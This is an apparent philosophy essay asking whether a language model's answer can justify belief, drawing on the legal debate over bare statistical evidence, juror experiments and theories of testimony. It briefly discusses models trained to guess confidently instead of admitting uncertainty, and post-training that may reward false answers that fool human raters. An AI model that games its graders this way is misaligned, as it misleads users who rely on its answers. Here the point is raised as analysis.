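# Can the say-so of a language model justify belief? Statistical evidence, legal proof and reliance on AI answers

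## What is at issue when someone believes a language model?

A language model is a computer system that developers train on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of writing continues, and then train further to answer questions. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) write in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that models often replace search engines, and that people also turn to them for personal and highly specialised advice. Whether a model's answer can justify a belief is a question for epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. It raises an older dispute in that field about whether statistics alone can settle what happened in a particular case.

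Suppose a user asks a language model what year two small states signed an obscure fishing treaty. The model replies "1887", with no source or hedge. The user believes the answer, and it is correct.

The belief is true, but one can ask what else counts in its favor. The user has never seen the treaty and did not check the date elsewhere. The user's only evidence is that the model produced these four digits, plus whatever the user knows about how often such answers are right.

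### How the answer comes about

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they run a huge amount of text through the system and score its guesses about what comes next. The score is a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the text that actually followed. The penalty is about 0.7 if the system gave the right next word a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave that word one chance in a hundred. Many small adjustments to the system's internal numbers bring the average penalty down. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes the result as a "base model" that approximates the distribution of the text it learned from.

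Post-training then turns this predictor of documents into something that answers questions. Developers reward replies that people or automatic graders judge to be good, which makes the system more likely to produce similar replies. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), recent improvements have come increasingly from post-training and extra computation at the time of use, more than from making models bigger. The model uses some of that extra computation to write out working steps before its final answer.

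Post-training does not reliably teach a model to decline to answer when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues point out that most standard tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, much as a student does better on a multiple-choice exam by guessing than by leaving questions blank.

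When the question about the treaty arrives, the system may first run a search and add the documents it finds to the question. The model then computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and the software picks one, usually by a weighted random draw. This process repeats until the answer is complete. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives "1887" a probability of 0.55, gives "1886" 0.15, and spreads the rest over other years. About 45 out of a hundred runs would then produce a year other than 1887. The user sees only one run, and "1887" looks the same on the screen whether its probability was 0.55 or 0.99. Developers can set the software to always pick the most likely option. Repeated runs will then mostly agree, even though the model's probabilities are still spread over several years.

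In a real case from May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, for the birthday of one of the paper's authors, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three tries, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

So "statistical predictor" is a fair description, since a language model is trained to fit text statistically and its output is drawn from a probability distribution. Frequencies in the training text can also lead it to answer against better evidence. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) gives a formal model of this, in which an association that was common in training overrides the one that the prompt supports. If the same two states had signed a far more famous treaty in 1878, a language model might give that date instead of the right one, even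 with the right document in its prompt.

The description covers how developers train the system and what form its output takes, but not what happens in between. Kalai and colleagues observe that human speakers also produce one word at a time, and that this doesn't show how they arrived at the words. Their letter-counting example shows that two statistical predictors of text can differ in how well they answer the same question. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and got the correct answer, 1. In the treaty case, likewise, the model might be reproducing a date that occurred in dozens of documents, or it might be producing a year that is typical for treaties of that kind.

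### Hallucination and calibration

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact without support from its sources. By this definition, a model that faithfully repeats a misprint from a reference book has made an error but has not hallucinated. A model that makes up a year and happens to get it right has not hallucinated either, because the statement is true. Kalai and colleagues mention a rival definition that covers any output without grounding in the training data or the prompt, which would include the lucky guess. For someone deciding whether to believe the answer, the lucky guess is at least as troubling as the misprint.

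Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of being right. On days when a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. But a calibrated forecast can still be useless. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

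A calibrated language model can still hallucinate, and for base models calibration can even require it. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) considered arbitrary facts, which no one could work out from patterns in the data. They proved that a calibrated base model will produce falsehoods about such facts at a rate close to the share of them that occur exactly once in the training text. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many of the facts in a sample appear only once, many more are probably missing from it, and a model fitted to the sample has to spread its probability over guesses about the missing ones. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, one should expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

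The same analysis found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that tend to recur. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, for example. Whether this applies to a minor treaty's year depends on how many documents mention it. The year is also somewhat less arbitrary than a birthday, because the names of the signatories already narrow the range. The theorem concerns base models, and its conclusion doesn't hold for a system that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise outputs "I don't know". Post-training can also make calibration worse. The base version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but the version after reinforcement learning was less so.

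All of these probabilities also differ from the one the user cares about, which is the probability that the year is correct. The model's 0.55 is the probability that certain text comes next. If a popular website has the date wrong and a hundred others have copied it, the wrong year may be by far the most likely text.

### Four things the user might have

The user who reads "1887" could gain a high credence, a justified outright belief, knowledge, or a good reason to act. People often treat these as the same thing in conversation, which is usually harmless but causes problems here.

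Credence is a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. Philosophers have traditionally tied it to betting. Someone with a credence of 0.9 that the treaty dates from 1887 would pay up to about 90 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it does. Outright belief is taking the claim to be true. According to Buchak's *Belief, Credence, and Norms*, belief rules out alternatives that credence leaves open. Someone who believes that the year is 1887 rules out every other year, while someone with a credence of 0.9, or even 0.99, still treats other years as possible. If the date turns out to be 1886, a user who believed it was 1887 was mistaken, but a user who only thought 1887 very likely need not have been, because unlikely things happen.

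Belief and credence may also depend on different evidence. Jackson (2018), in *Belief, credence, and evidence*, discusses an example of Buchak's in which someone's phone disappears from a room that held only two people, Jake and Barbara. Suppose the owner knows neither of them well but knows that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones. The owner's credence that Jake did it should then be ten elevenths, or about 0.91, and the owner should bet on Jake if forced to bet. Yet it seems wrong to believe that Jake is the thief, since nothing in the evidence is about Jake in particular. Those who hold the threshold view disagree. They think a belief is justified once its probability on the evidence is high enough, so a high enough probability would justify believing that Jake did it.

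Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) contrasts evidentialists, who hold that a belief is justified if it fits the believer's evidence, with process reliabilists, who hold that it is justified if it comes from a process that yields a high proportion of true beliefs. A user who trusts a very accurate model for no reason may meet the reliabilist's standard but not the evidentialist's. The reverse may be true of a careful user who hasn't noticed that a once accurate model has got worse. Both sides normally accept that a justified belief can be false.

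A belief must be true to count as knowledge, but truth is not enough. Someone who is convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if they turn out to be right. In 1963 the American philosopher Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples to the once natural view that knowledge is justified true belief, and epistemologists now call such cases Gettier cases. An older example comes from Bertrand Russell. Alice glances at a clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two. She is right, but the clock stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. Her belief is justified, since reading a clock is a good way to tell the time, yet it seems plain that she does not know what time it is.

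The treaty user may be in Alice's position. If the model had no information about the date and picked 1887 from a range of plausible years, its answer was right in the way the stopped clock was right. If the date appeared in many places in the training text, the comparison fails. The user cannot tell from the answer which of these happened.

On one view, whether to act on an answer depends mainly on the stakes and how easy it is to check, and need not depend on belief or knowledge. In a pub quiz that does not penalise wrong answers, a credence of 0.3 in 1887 is reason enough to write it down, provided that no other year is more likely. A lawyer about to cite the treaty in a brief, who could check the date by telephoning an archive, should probably do so even with a credence of 0.95. Buchak notes that some philosophers disagree, holding that a rational person acts only on what they know.

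### Possible worlds and closeness

Alice was right by luck, and philosophers have tried to explain this kind of luck by asking what would have happened if things had been a little different. They speak of possible worlds, which are ways things could have been, including the way they actually are. A world is close to the actual one if it closely resembles it. On David Lewis's account, as summarised in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, "if P had been so, Q would have been so" is true if Q holds in the closest world in which P holds. If Alice had looked at the clock at five past two, she would still have believed, wrongly, that it was two, and that world is very close to the actual one.

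A possible world can be close to ours and still be improbable. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, uses a national lottery to show this. A given ticket is overwhelmingly likely to lose, but the world in which it wins is close, because a few balls need only fall slightly differently. Similarity between worlds is a loose notion, though, and which worlds count as close can depend on the respect in which we compare them. In the treaty example, we can consider at least two kinds of change. We could keep the history fixed and let the model's random draw come out differently, which is a very small change. Or we could suppose that the two states had signed in 1888, so that the archives and textbooks would also have given 1888 as the date, and ask what the model would have produced.

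### From bare statistics to a model's word

Many philosophers hold that a lottery ticket holder is not entitled to believe outright that the ticket has lost just because the odds against it are long, and courts often resist finding against someone on statistical evidence alone. If they are right, statistics alone do not justify belief about a single case. Since a language model is a statistical predictor, this raises the question of whether its word justifies the user's belief about the treaty.

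The worry is natural, but it is not yet an argument. It depends on the premise about bare statistics, which defenders of the threshold view reject. It also depends on an inference from how the model works to what kind of evidence its answer gives the user, and that inference is far from obvious. Another open question is whether a model's output can be called its "word" at all, or whether only a person can testify.

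The answer may also differ for knowledge and for justification. Pritchard argues that nobody can come to know something simply by trusting generative AI, though he grants that such systems are accurate most of the time. His conclusion allows that a user who also checks the answer can come to know. It does not follow that the user who believed the answer "1887" without checking did anything improper, unless, as some philosophers think, people ought to believe only what they know. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists on a separate question, whether the model itself can know anything. The user's position does not obviously depend on the answer to that question, since people learn the temperature from thermometers, which know nothing.

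Suppose a second user asks the same model about another obscure treaty, gets a year in the same flat tone, and believes it, though the year is wrong. This user lacks knowledge because the belief is false. But if both users had the same grounds, and the model is equally reliable about both treaties, then on either of the usual accounts of justification, both beliefs are justified or neither is.

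## Why do courts accept a fallible witness but resist better odds?

The best-known case of a court refusing to rely on odds began at about one in the morning on 6 February 1941. Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when a bus came toward her at about forty miles an hour. She swerved right and hit a parked car, and the bus drove on. Afterwards she could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair".

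She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a franchise to run a bus line on that street. Its timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a half-hour trip that included Main Street. She had been driving toward Winthrop Highlands, so a Rapid Transit bus was due to come the other way at about the right time. The trial judge still directed a verdict for the company, so the jury never decided the case.

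Massachusetts's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, agreed with the judge in *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (1945). Justice Spalding pointed out that private and chartered buses could also use Main Street, and wrote that perhaps "the mathematical chances somewhat favor" the driver's claim, but this was not enough. The opinion borrows two comparisons from an earlier case. Colored cars may outnumber black ones among those made in a given year, but a court can't conclude from this that an undescribed car from that year is colored. It also can't conclude that a particular man did not die of cancer just because most men don't.

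### More likely than not

The usual standard of proof in a civil case, where one party sues another, is the preponderance of the evidence, also called the balance of probabilities. Textbooks explain it as a probability above 50%. The English judge Denning wrote in 1947 that the evidence meets this standard if the tribunal can say "We think it more probable than not". Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, which Denning described as a high degree of probability that need not reach certainty.

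The philosopher Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, argues that by the textbook standard the driver should have won, because her evidence made it more likely than not that the bus belonged to Rapid Transit. But Spalding defined the standard as requiring the claim to appear more probable in the sense that "actual belief in its truth" exists in the minds of the tribunal, even if some doubts remain. The court therefore required outright belief, not just a credence a little above one half. This doesn't explain why a tribunal may not form that belief on the basis of good odds.

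The real case doesn't test that question cleanly, because nobody put a percentage on Rapid Transit's share of the traffic. Writers on evidence therefore use a simpler version called Blue Bus, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) credits to the legal scholar Laurence Tribe. In Smith's version, a bus causes harm on a city street and nobody sees it happen, but 90% of the buses operating in the area that day belonged to the Blue Bus Company. It seems plainly unjust to hold the company liable just because it is large.

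In another version of the case, an eyewitness testifies that the bus was a Blue Bus bus, and there is no market-share evidence. If nothing casts doubt on the testimony, a court would normally find against the company. Yet the witness may have misread a logo or may be lying to hurt the company, and Smith doubts that anyone asked to estimate the probability that the testimony is true would put it as high as 90%. If the right figure is 70%, about thirty in a hundred verdicts based on such testimony would be wrong, compared with about ten in a hundred based on the market share.

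In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012) set both the witness's reliability and Blue Bus's share of the area's buses at 70%, so a difference in probability cannot explain why courts treat the cases differently. They also observe that the witness's evidence is statistical in a way. The bus in the accident belongs to the group of buses that she would identify as Blue Bus buses, and 70% of that group are. In the other case, it belongs to the group of buses in the area, and 70% of those are Blue Bus buses too. It is hard to say why belonging to the first group should support a verdict when belonging to the second does not.

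One practical reply is that a plaintiff whose only evidence is market share may not have looked very hard for anything better, or may be hiding it. Another is that a rule letting such plaintiffs win would make the largest company pay for every unexplained accident in town, penalising it for its size. Both replies have some force in Blue Bus, but they don't apply well to the criminal examples.

### Ninety-nine out of a hundred

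During a riot, a hundred people walk out of an electronics store carrying televisions. The till recorded one sale, and the cashier gave no receipt. Police stop Joe, one of the hundred, and learn nothing else about him. The probability that he stole his television is 99%, and Smith holds that convicting him on this basis would seriously wrong him.

Smith compares this with a case in which a thief takes a single television, a witness names Joe, and police find the television in Joe's possession. This evidence might well be enough to convict him. The witness could still be lying and somebody could have planted the television, so Smith suspects that Joe's guilt is less than 99% probable. A reader who thinks it is more probable than that can enlarge the riot until the statistics make Joe's guilt more probable than the witness could.

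The legal scholar Charles Nesson's prison yard example has the same structure. Ninety-nine of the hundred prisoners exercising in a yard attack and kill a guard. The other prisoner takes no part, but no evidence shows which one it was, so each is 99% likely to be guilty. The South Korean psychologists 석 and 김 (2013), in *평결 단에서 웰스효과의 확인과 평결 오류 험성 지각의 향*, cite a 1982 survey that asked 171 US federal judges how probable guilt must be to count as proven beyond reasonable doubt. The median answer was 90%, so on the numbers alone the prosecution has more than it needs. The prosecutor can't be accused of failing to look for better evidence either, because there isn't any.

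If the figure justified convicting one prisoner, it would justify convicting all hundred, even though the court would know that one of them was innocent. This doesn't explain the resistance, because a court that convicts on strong testimony also knows that it will convict some innocent people over enough trials. In this respect, the prison case differs only in that all the defendants were in one place.

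The worry extends beyond punishment. Smith thinks it would be unjust to tell Joe's family and employer that he is a looter with only the 99% to go on, and unjust even to believe it silently. On Smith's view, we may believe that Joe very probably stole a television, but not that he did, which matches the common verdict on Jake and the missing phone. These cases all involve accusations, though, and perhaps people are just reluctant to think badly of someone based on a group they belong to. An example without a suspect would help to settle that.

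### The lottery and the newspaper

Enoch and colleagues describe someone who buys a lottery ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning. The draw has taken place, but the ticket holder hasn't heard the result. Most people would say that the ticket holder doesn't know that the ticket has lost, even if it has.

In the other version, the chance of winning is one in a thousand, and the ticket holder checks a newspaper and sees different winning numbers. Suppose that if the ticket had won, the paper would still have had a one in a thousand chance of printing the wrong numbers. The probability that the ticket won despite the report is then about a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. This is the same as before, but most people would say that this ticket holder knows the ticket lost. Denying that would mean denying that anyone learns anything from newspapers.

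No one in this example is on trial or risks their reputation, so neither the unfairness of accusing people nor the special purposes of courts can explain the difference. But the example is about knowledge, and its implications for justified belief are less clear. In two studies by the philosopher John Turri and the psychologist Ori Friedman, reported in Ebert et al. (2018), about 90% of participants denied that one can know from the odds alone that a lottery ticket has lost, but about 80% thought that one could justifiably believe it. Philosophers who hold that odds alone never justify outright belief therefore can't claim that ordinary opinion about lotteries supports them.

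### What mock jurors do

In 1992 the psychologist Gary Wells tested whether ordinary people share the courts' reluctance. He asked participants to act as jurors in a civil suit by a Mrs. Prob, whose dog had been killed by a bus. Mrs. Prob is color-blind, and only two companies use the road, the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company. Every participant read about the same accident, but different groups received different evidence.

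One group learned that Blue Bus accounted for 80% of the traffic on the road. Another heard from an attendant at a weigh station about ten minutes' drive away, who had written "blue bus" in a logbook ten minutes before the accident. Past entries showed that the attendant got the color right 80% of the time. On average, both groups estimated a probability of around 80% that a blue bus was responsible. But only 8.2% of participants in the traffic group found the company liable, compared with 67.1% in the logbook group.

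If anything, the logbook deserved less confidence than the market share. *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability* (Tripp, 2010) reprints a version of the case in which the attendant mistakes blue for grey as often as grey for blue, but it gives no figure for how common each company's buses are. If the two are equally common, then out of a hundred buses the attendant will correctly log forty blue ones as blue and wrongly log ten grey ones as blue, so a "blue" entry is right 80% of the time. If four buses in five are grey, there will be sixteen correct "blue" entries and sixteen wrong ones, so a "blue" entry is right only half the time. The market-share evidence does not depend on a missing figure of this kind.

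Wells also used two cases about tire tracks. In one, an official compared the tracks on the dog with every bus in the county and found that they matched 80% of Blue Bus's ten buses and 20% of Grey Bus's ten. In the other, the official used a matching method that was right 80% of the time and testified on that basis that a blue bus had killed the dog. 석 and 김 report that participants gave average probabilities of 60 to 70% in both cases, but found Blue Bus liable 10 to 20% of the time in the first and 60 to 70% of the time in the second. This result counts against the view that jurors want evidence from the scene of the event, because the tracks came from the dog itself and most jurors still treated them much like a market share.

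Later researchers have repeated the finding several times. In *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence* (Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé, 1999), the two tire-track cases produced average probabilities of 73% and 75%, but 30% and 60% of participants, respectively, found the company liable. A third group read that a computer program had compared the tracks and concluded that a blue bus was responsible. They put the probability at 78%, and 54% found the company liable, which was not significantly different from the 60% for the human official, so the effect did not require a human witness. In another experiment, the tracks either fully matched eight blue buses and two grey ones, or partially matched one bus of each color, at 80% for the blue bus and 20% for the grey. Blue Bus was found liable by 25% of participants in the full-match version and 47% in the partial one. The researchers' explanation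 is that people hesitate to find against a defendant when they can easily picture the other company's bus being responsible, and a grey bus with perfectly matching tires is easy to picture.

석 and 김 ran the tire-track cases with South Korean students, replacing the dog with a laptop. The probabilities were again almost equal, at about 75% and 74%. Six of the fifteen students who read only the matching percentages found the company liable, compared with eleven of the fourteen who also read the official's conclusion. The groups were small because 17 of the original 46 students were excluded for failing a question about what the civil standard means. In a second experiment, which used only the matching percentages, 27 of 30 students found the company liable when a mistaken verdict would do it little harm, compared with 17 of 30 when a mistake would do it a lot of harm. The high figure of 27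 may have another cause, since the experimenters had explained the civil standard to these students beforehand.

Misunderstanding the standard of proof doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. In *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions*, McKinlay (2017) tested 67 law students to see whether describing "more probable than not" as 51% helped, and concluded that probabilistic evidence "still defies correct liability assignment".

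Calling a verdict "correct" here assumes that the jurors are mistaken, and the experiments can't show whether they are. But one result should worry those who treat jurors' instincts as a guide to good evidence. In *Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making*, Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes (2012) added a witness whose testimony was completely uninformative. Participants rightly kept their probability estimates the same, but their verdicts changed. Whatever leads people to prefer a witness to market-share evidence can also lead them to prefer a worthless witness to none.

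### Where courts do accept numbers

Courts do not always resist statistics. In *Kaminsky v. Hertz Corp* (1979), Joyce Kaminsky had lost her right eye when a sheet of ice came off a truck with a Hertz logo and smashed a passing car's windshield. Both sides accepted that Hertz owned about 90% of the trucks with its logo. The rest belonged to licensees, franchisees and buyers of old trucks who had not repainted them. The trial judge ruled for Hertz, reasoning that a jury could only guess who owned the truck. The Michigan Court of Appeals reversed that ruling and sent the case back.

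The court decided only that a jury could hear the claim. It did not hold the company liable on statistics, although philosophers sometimes cite the case that way and Smith describes it as a finding of liability. Even so, the decision differed from the one in Massachusetts, where the judges had refused to let a jury hear Betty Smith's claim.

There was also evidence against Hertz besides the 90% figure. A couple had followed the truck for about two miles and had seen the logo and no other name. Michigan law required heavy vehicles to display the owner's name in letters at least three inches high, so the absence of another name pointed to Hertz. The judges added that a firm that puts its name on a truck should be held responsible for it unless it can show that the truck isn't its own, and that Hertz had the records to show this if it was true. The 90% figure measured how reliably the logo indicated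 ownership, much as the 80% figure measured the reliability of the attendant's logbook.

Some US appellate courts have gone further with DNA and held that a cold hit is enough for a conviction without any other support, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In a cold hit, investigators find a suspect by running a genetic profile from the crime scene through a database, and the match may be almost the only evidence at trial. In a Missouri case from 2008, Judge Hardwick accepted a match with one chance in a quintillion of another source, provided that the place, amount and type of the material ruled out casual contact. Scholars disagree about whether a cold hit is bare statistical evidence.

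Courts have also rejected statistics because they were bad. In 1964 a Los Angeles prosecutor multiplied together guesses about how common features such as beards, mustaches, blond hair and yellow convertibles were, and got one chance in twelve million that a random couple would have them all. The jury convicted Janet and Malcolm Collins. California's Supreme Court reversed the conviction in 1968 because the individual figures had no reliable basis and because multiplying them assumes that the features are unrelated, when men with beards often have mustaches too. The puzzle arises only when everyone accepts that the number is right, so this case has no bearing on it.

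A number, then, can't be what makes evidence bare statistics. The tire-matching official gave one, and so did the parties in *Kaminsky*. Anyone who studied the newspaper's misprints could give one for the lottery report. *Smith v. Rapid Transit* is the standard example of a claim that rested on odds, yet it had no number.

Looking at how the evidence supports the claim works better. Bare statistical evidence supports a claim about one case only through the proportion of similar cases in which such a claim is true. This definition sorts most of the examples as people want them sorted, but it depends heavily on the word "only". Enoch and colleagues argue that distinguishing the eyewitness's report as being about this particular bus renames the problem without solving it, because the market share also supports a claim about this particular bus, namely that it was probably blue.

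### What a solution has to do

Anyone defending the courts has to find a feature, other than a higher probability of being right, that the eyewitness and the newspaper have and the market share and the lottery odds lack. It should also give believable answers in harder cases, such as the Hertz logo and the tracks on the dog, though not necessarily answers every juror would accept. The main proposals are that the evidence would have been different if the claim were false, that the belief could not easily have been false, and that the claim would need more explanation if it were false than if it were true. Those who think high probability is enough reject the task and say courts and jurors should change their minds.

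Anyone who identifies such a feature must also explain why it matters. Enoch and colleagues distinguish practical reasons for the courts' preference, such as the incentives that verdicts create, from reasons to do with knowledge and justified belief. A good practical reason may apply only to courts. It would not explain why the lottery ticket holder does not know the ticket will lose, and it would give nobody a reason to distrust an encyclopedia or a language model. An explanation based on knowledge or justification would apply much more widely.

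Even then, what works for belief may not work in court. Smith considers a proposal based on the philosopher Timothy Williamson's view that a person's evidence is everything the person knows. On this proposal, someone who hears from an honest eyewitness that Joe stole a television comes to know that he did. Joe's guilt is then part of that person's evidence, which makes it certain given that evidence, and the 99% loses its supposed advantage. A court can't reason this way because legal rules determine what counts as evidence at trial, and under those rules the evidence is the witness's statement, not the fact that Joe is guilty.

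Any defense of the courts must also account for the errors this practice causes. If the only evidence in a hundred accidents is the company's 90% market share, a court that rejects every claim avoids ten wrong verdicts against the company but turns away ninety people its buses injured. If a 70% reliable witness names the company in another hundred accidents, the same court finds for every plaintiff, and thirty of those verdicts are wrong.

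## Is a model's answer testimony, an instrument reading or something else?

Unlike the company's share of the buses, the Blue Bus witness's report of what she saw is testimony. If a language model's answer is also testimony, a user who reads "1887" may be in much the same position as the court that hears the witness. If the answer is more like a gauge reading, the user may first need evidence that the model is reliable.

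The difference matters most for a newcomer. Suppose the user asking about the treaty has never tried a language model and doesn't know how often such systems are right. Many philosophers think that people have a default right to believe what others tell them. If that right covers language models, the newcomer is entitled to believe that the treaty dates from 1887 until they have a reason to doubt it. If it doesn't, the newcomer shouldn't believe the date yet, even if the model is extremely accurate.

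### What a hearer needs

Reductionists deny this default right. Their view goes back at least to the Scottish philosopher David Hume in the 1740s. They hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think that testimony is reliable, and that these reasons can't ultimately rest on more testimony. Believing a friend is then an ordinary inference. The hearer remembers that the friend has usually been right about such things and concludes that the friend is right this time.

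People may have too few reasons of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a traveler who arrives in a new country and asks a stranger for directions to a hotel. The traveler knows almost nothing about the stranger but still seems entitled to believe the answer. Three-year-olds also believe their parents without having checked their track record. Some reductionists reply that the context gives the traveler more evidence than one might think.

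Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless there is reason to doubt it. Thomas Reid thought that people naturally tend to tell the truth, believe what they hear and have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey tests the anti-reductionist view with an example. Someone sees aliens drop a notebook and reads in it, in what looks like English, that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. Nothing suggests that the report is false, but believing it would be rash. A language model is a bit like the notebook to a newcomer, who sees that it produces good English but knows nothing about how it came to do so.

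Defenders of the assurance view think both camps overlook the responsibility a speaker takes when telling someone something. Someone who tells a friend that the ice cream shop is open guarantees that it is, and this guarantee justifies the friend's belief. On this view the guarantee isn't evidence, because it has to be given intentionally, whereas a fingerprint at the shop is evidence of a visit even if the visitor left it by accident. Critics imagine an eavesdropper, Evelyn, who knows as much about the speaker as the friend does. Nobody has assured her of anything, yet her belief seems just as well justified.

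Lackey requires the speaker's statements to be reliable and the hearer to have some independent reason for relying on them, though a much weaker one than reductionists demand. The speaker doesn't have to believe what she says.

### The creationist teacher

Lackey defends that last claim with the example of Stella, a teacher who doesn't believe in human evolution because she is a creationist. Stella has read the textbooks, and she tells her fourth-grade class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. The children believe her, and Lackey thinks they come to know it, although Stella doesn't know it herself because she doesn't believe it.

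Reductionists can agree, provided the children have some evidence that their teachers are reliable. Anti-reductionists can agree too, since the children have no reason to doubt Stella. But several leading anti-reductionists also hold that a hearer can learn from a speaker only what the speaker knows, which makes the case awkward for them. The implications of the assurance view are less clear, because Stella vouches for the claim in class but wouldn't stand behind it at home.

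Pritchard uses the same example for a different purpose. He accepts that the pupils should rely on what Stella teaches, but he doesn't think she is trustworthy, because she says what her job requires whether or not she believes it. A pupil who had given up a creationist upbringing under her influence, and later found out about her, would feel betrayed. That seems right, but the pupil would have no reason to go back to creationism, because the discovery doesn't weaken the case for evolution.

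Stella's example applies to language models only up to a point. Her lessons are reliable because biologists worked out the facts and textbook authors wrote them down. A model resembles Stella when it answers 1887 because dozens of documents give that year, but when it just picks a likely-looking year, it is more like a teacher who hasn't read the textbook and makes up an answer.

### Can a machine testify?

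Freiman (2024) points out in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* that Lackey limits testimony to persons, because persons have intentions, desires and motives. Without that limit, Lackey's definition would seem to admit language models. It counts an act of communication as testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey information or the hearer reasonably takes it to do so. It therefore includes Sylvia Plath's diaries, which were published after her death and which she may not have meant anyone to read.

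Freiman finds three assumptions behind the common view that machines can't testify. A testifier must intend to testify, must be assessable as rational and responsible, and must be something people can trust as well as rely on. He accepts that machines meet none of these conditions. He doesn't think a chatbot's answer is an instrument reading either, because readings are signs, while a chatbot produces sentences.

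He therefore proposes a new category, AI-testimony, for statements that an AI system generates, that reach the user with no other person directly involved, and that the user experiences much like a human's statement. One example is a chatbot's sentence about how many vaccine doses people have received, which it puts together from World Health Organization data. A defibrillator's recorded instruction to attach the pads doesn't count, because no AI generated it.

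The category fits the treaty answer but does little to settle whether the user should believe it. On Freiman's definition, the user gains knowledge if these conditions hold and the statement is true. Read literally, that would count a lucky guess of 1887 as knowledge, so the definition needs a further condition about reliability, and whether to believe the answer then depends mostly on that condition. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, objects more generally that new or revised concepts of this sort do little to answer the important questions. Bell prefers to reason about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, the way scientists reason with analogies.

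Others think that machines do testify. *How is "AI testimony" possible?* (Weng Hong, 2026) argues that Freiman's in-between category is unnecessary. Billy Wheeler proposed that a machine can be a testifier if it can deceive or withhold information depending on the situation. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) doubted that chatbots such as the ChatGPT of the time met this condition.

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) draw a much harsher conclusion. Following the American philosopher Robert Brandom, they treat an assertion as a commitment that the speaker must be ready to defend and act on. On this view, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't try to grab a favorite toy and run, doesn't really mean it. They argue that nobody can hold a machine responsible for its claims, so its outputs justify belief only where one or more people accept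 responsibility for them. This seems too strong. Dark clouds are a good reason to expect rain even though nobody takes responsibility for them. Sparrow and Flenady could answer that whoever forecasts rain from the clouds takes responsibility for the forecast, but then the treaty user can take responsibility for the answer "1887" in the same way.

### Does the model believe its answer?

In a narrower argument about trust, Pritchard distinguishes trusting a person from trusting an object, such as a car to start on a frosty morning. Both involve reliance, but a person who lets someone down betrays them, whereas a car that won't start only disappoints them. Someone can also rely on a person without trusting them, as when a client relies on a slapdash tax adviser because the adviser's boss regularly audits the work.

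Pritchard argues that a trustworthy informant must at least present what they believe to be true. Generative AI can't meet this condition, in his view, because it doesn't understand its outputs and so can neither believe nor disbelieve them. This makes it different from a liar, who has beliefs but misrepresents them. He concludes that trusting it as we trust a friend is a mistake, as it would be with a thermometer. He notes that some researchers disagree about whether these systems understand, and he leaves open that later kinds of AI might be able to meet the condition.

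Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give a reason to think that some models have beliefs. If developers reward truthful answers in post-training, the model's internal states acquire the function of being true, and Hofweber and colleagues think that those states can then be beliefs. They grant that a model trained only to predict text has no beliefs, even if it contains representations of the world, because those representations are defective only if they make the predictions worse, whereas a belief is defective if it is false. They also reject the argument that models must know things because people learn things from them, since people can learn about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow even though snow has no knowledge.

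This argument can also support the opposite conclusion, because human raters reward answers they believe are true, and a false answer that fools them earns the same reward as a true one. The internal states may therefore only have the function of satisfying raters, just as they earlier had the function of predicting text. Grading answers automatically against known facts would come closer to rewarding truth. Bell mentions that some philosophers, including Cappelen and Dever, are optimistic that even present-day systems have mental states.

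If the optimists are right and the model believes that the treaty dates from 1887, that would answer Pritchard's objection to trusting it as one trusts a person. But it would give the user little more reason to accept the date, because sincere informants can be very unreliable. Stella is reliable about evolution without believing in it, so a model's lack of beliefs doesn't show that its answers are bad grounds for belief. Pritchard's claim that merely trusting generative AI never yields knowledge rests on a separate argument about how easily its answers could have been false.

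### Can a source give knowledge that it lacks?

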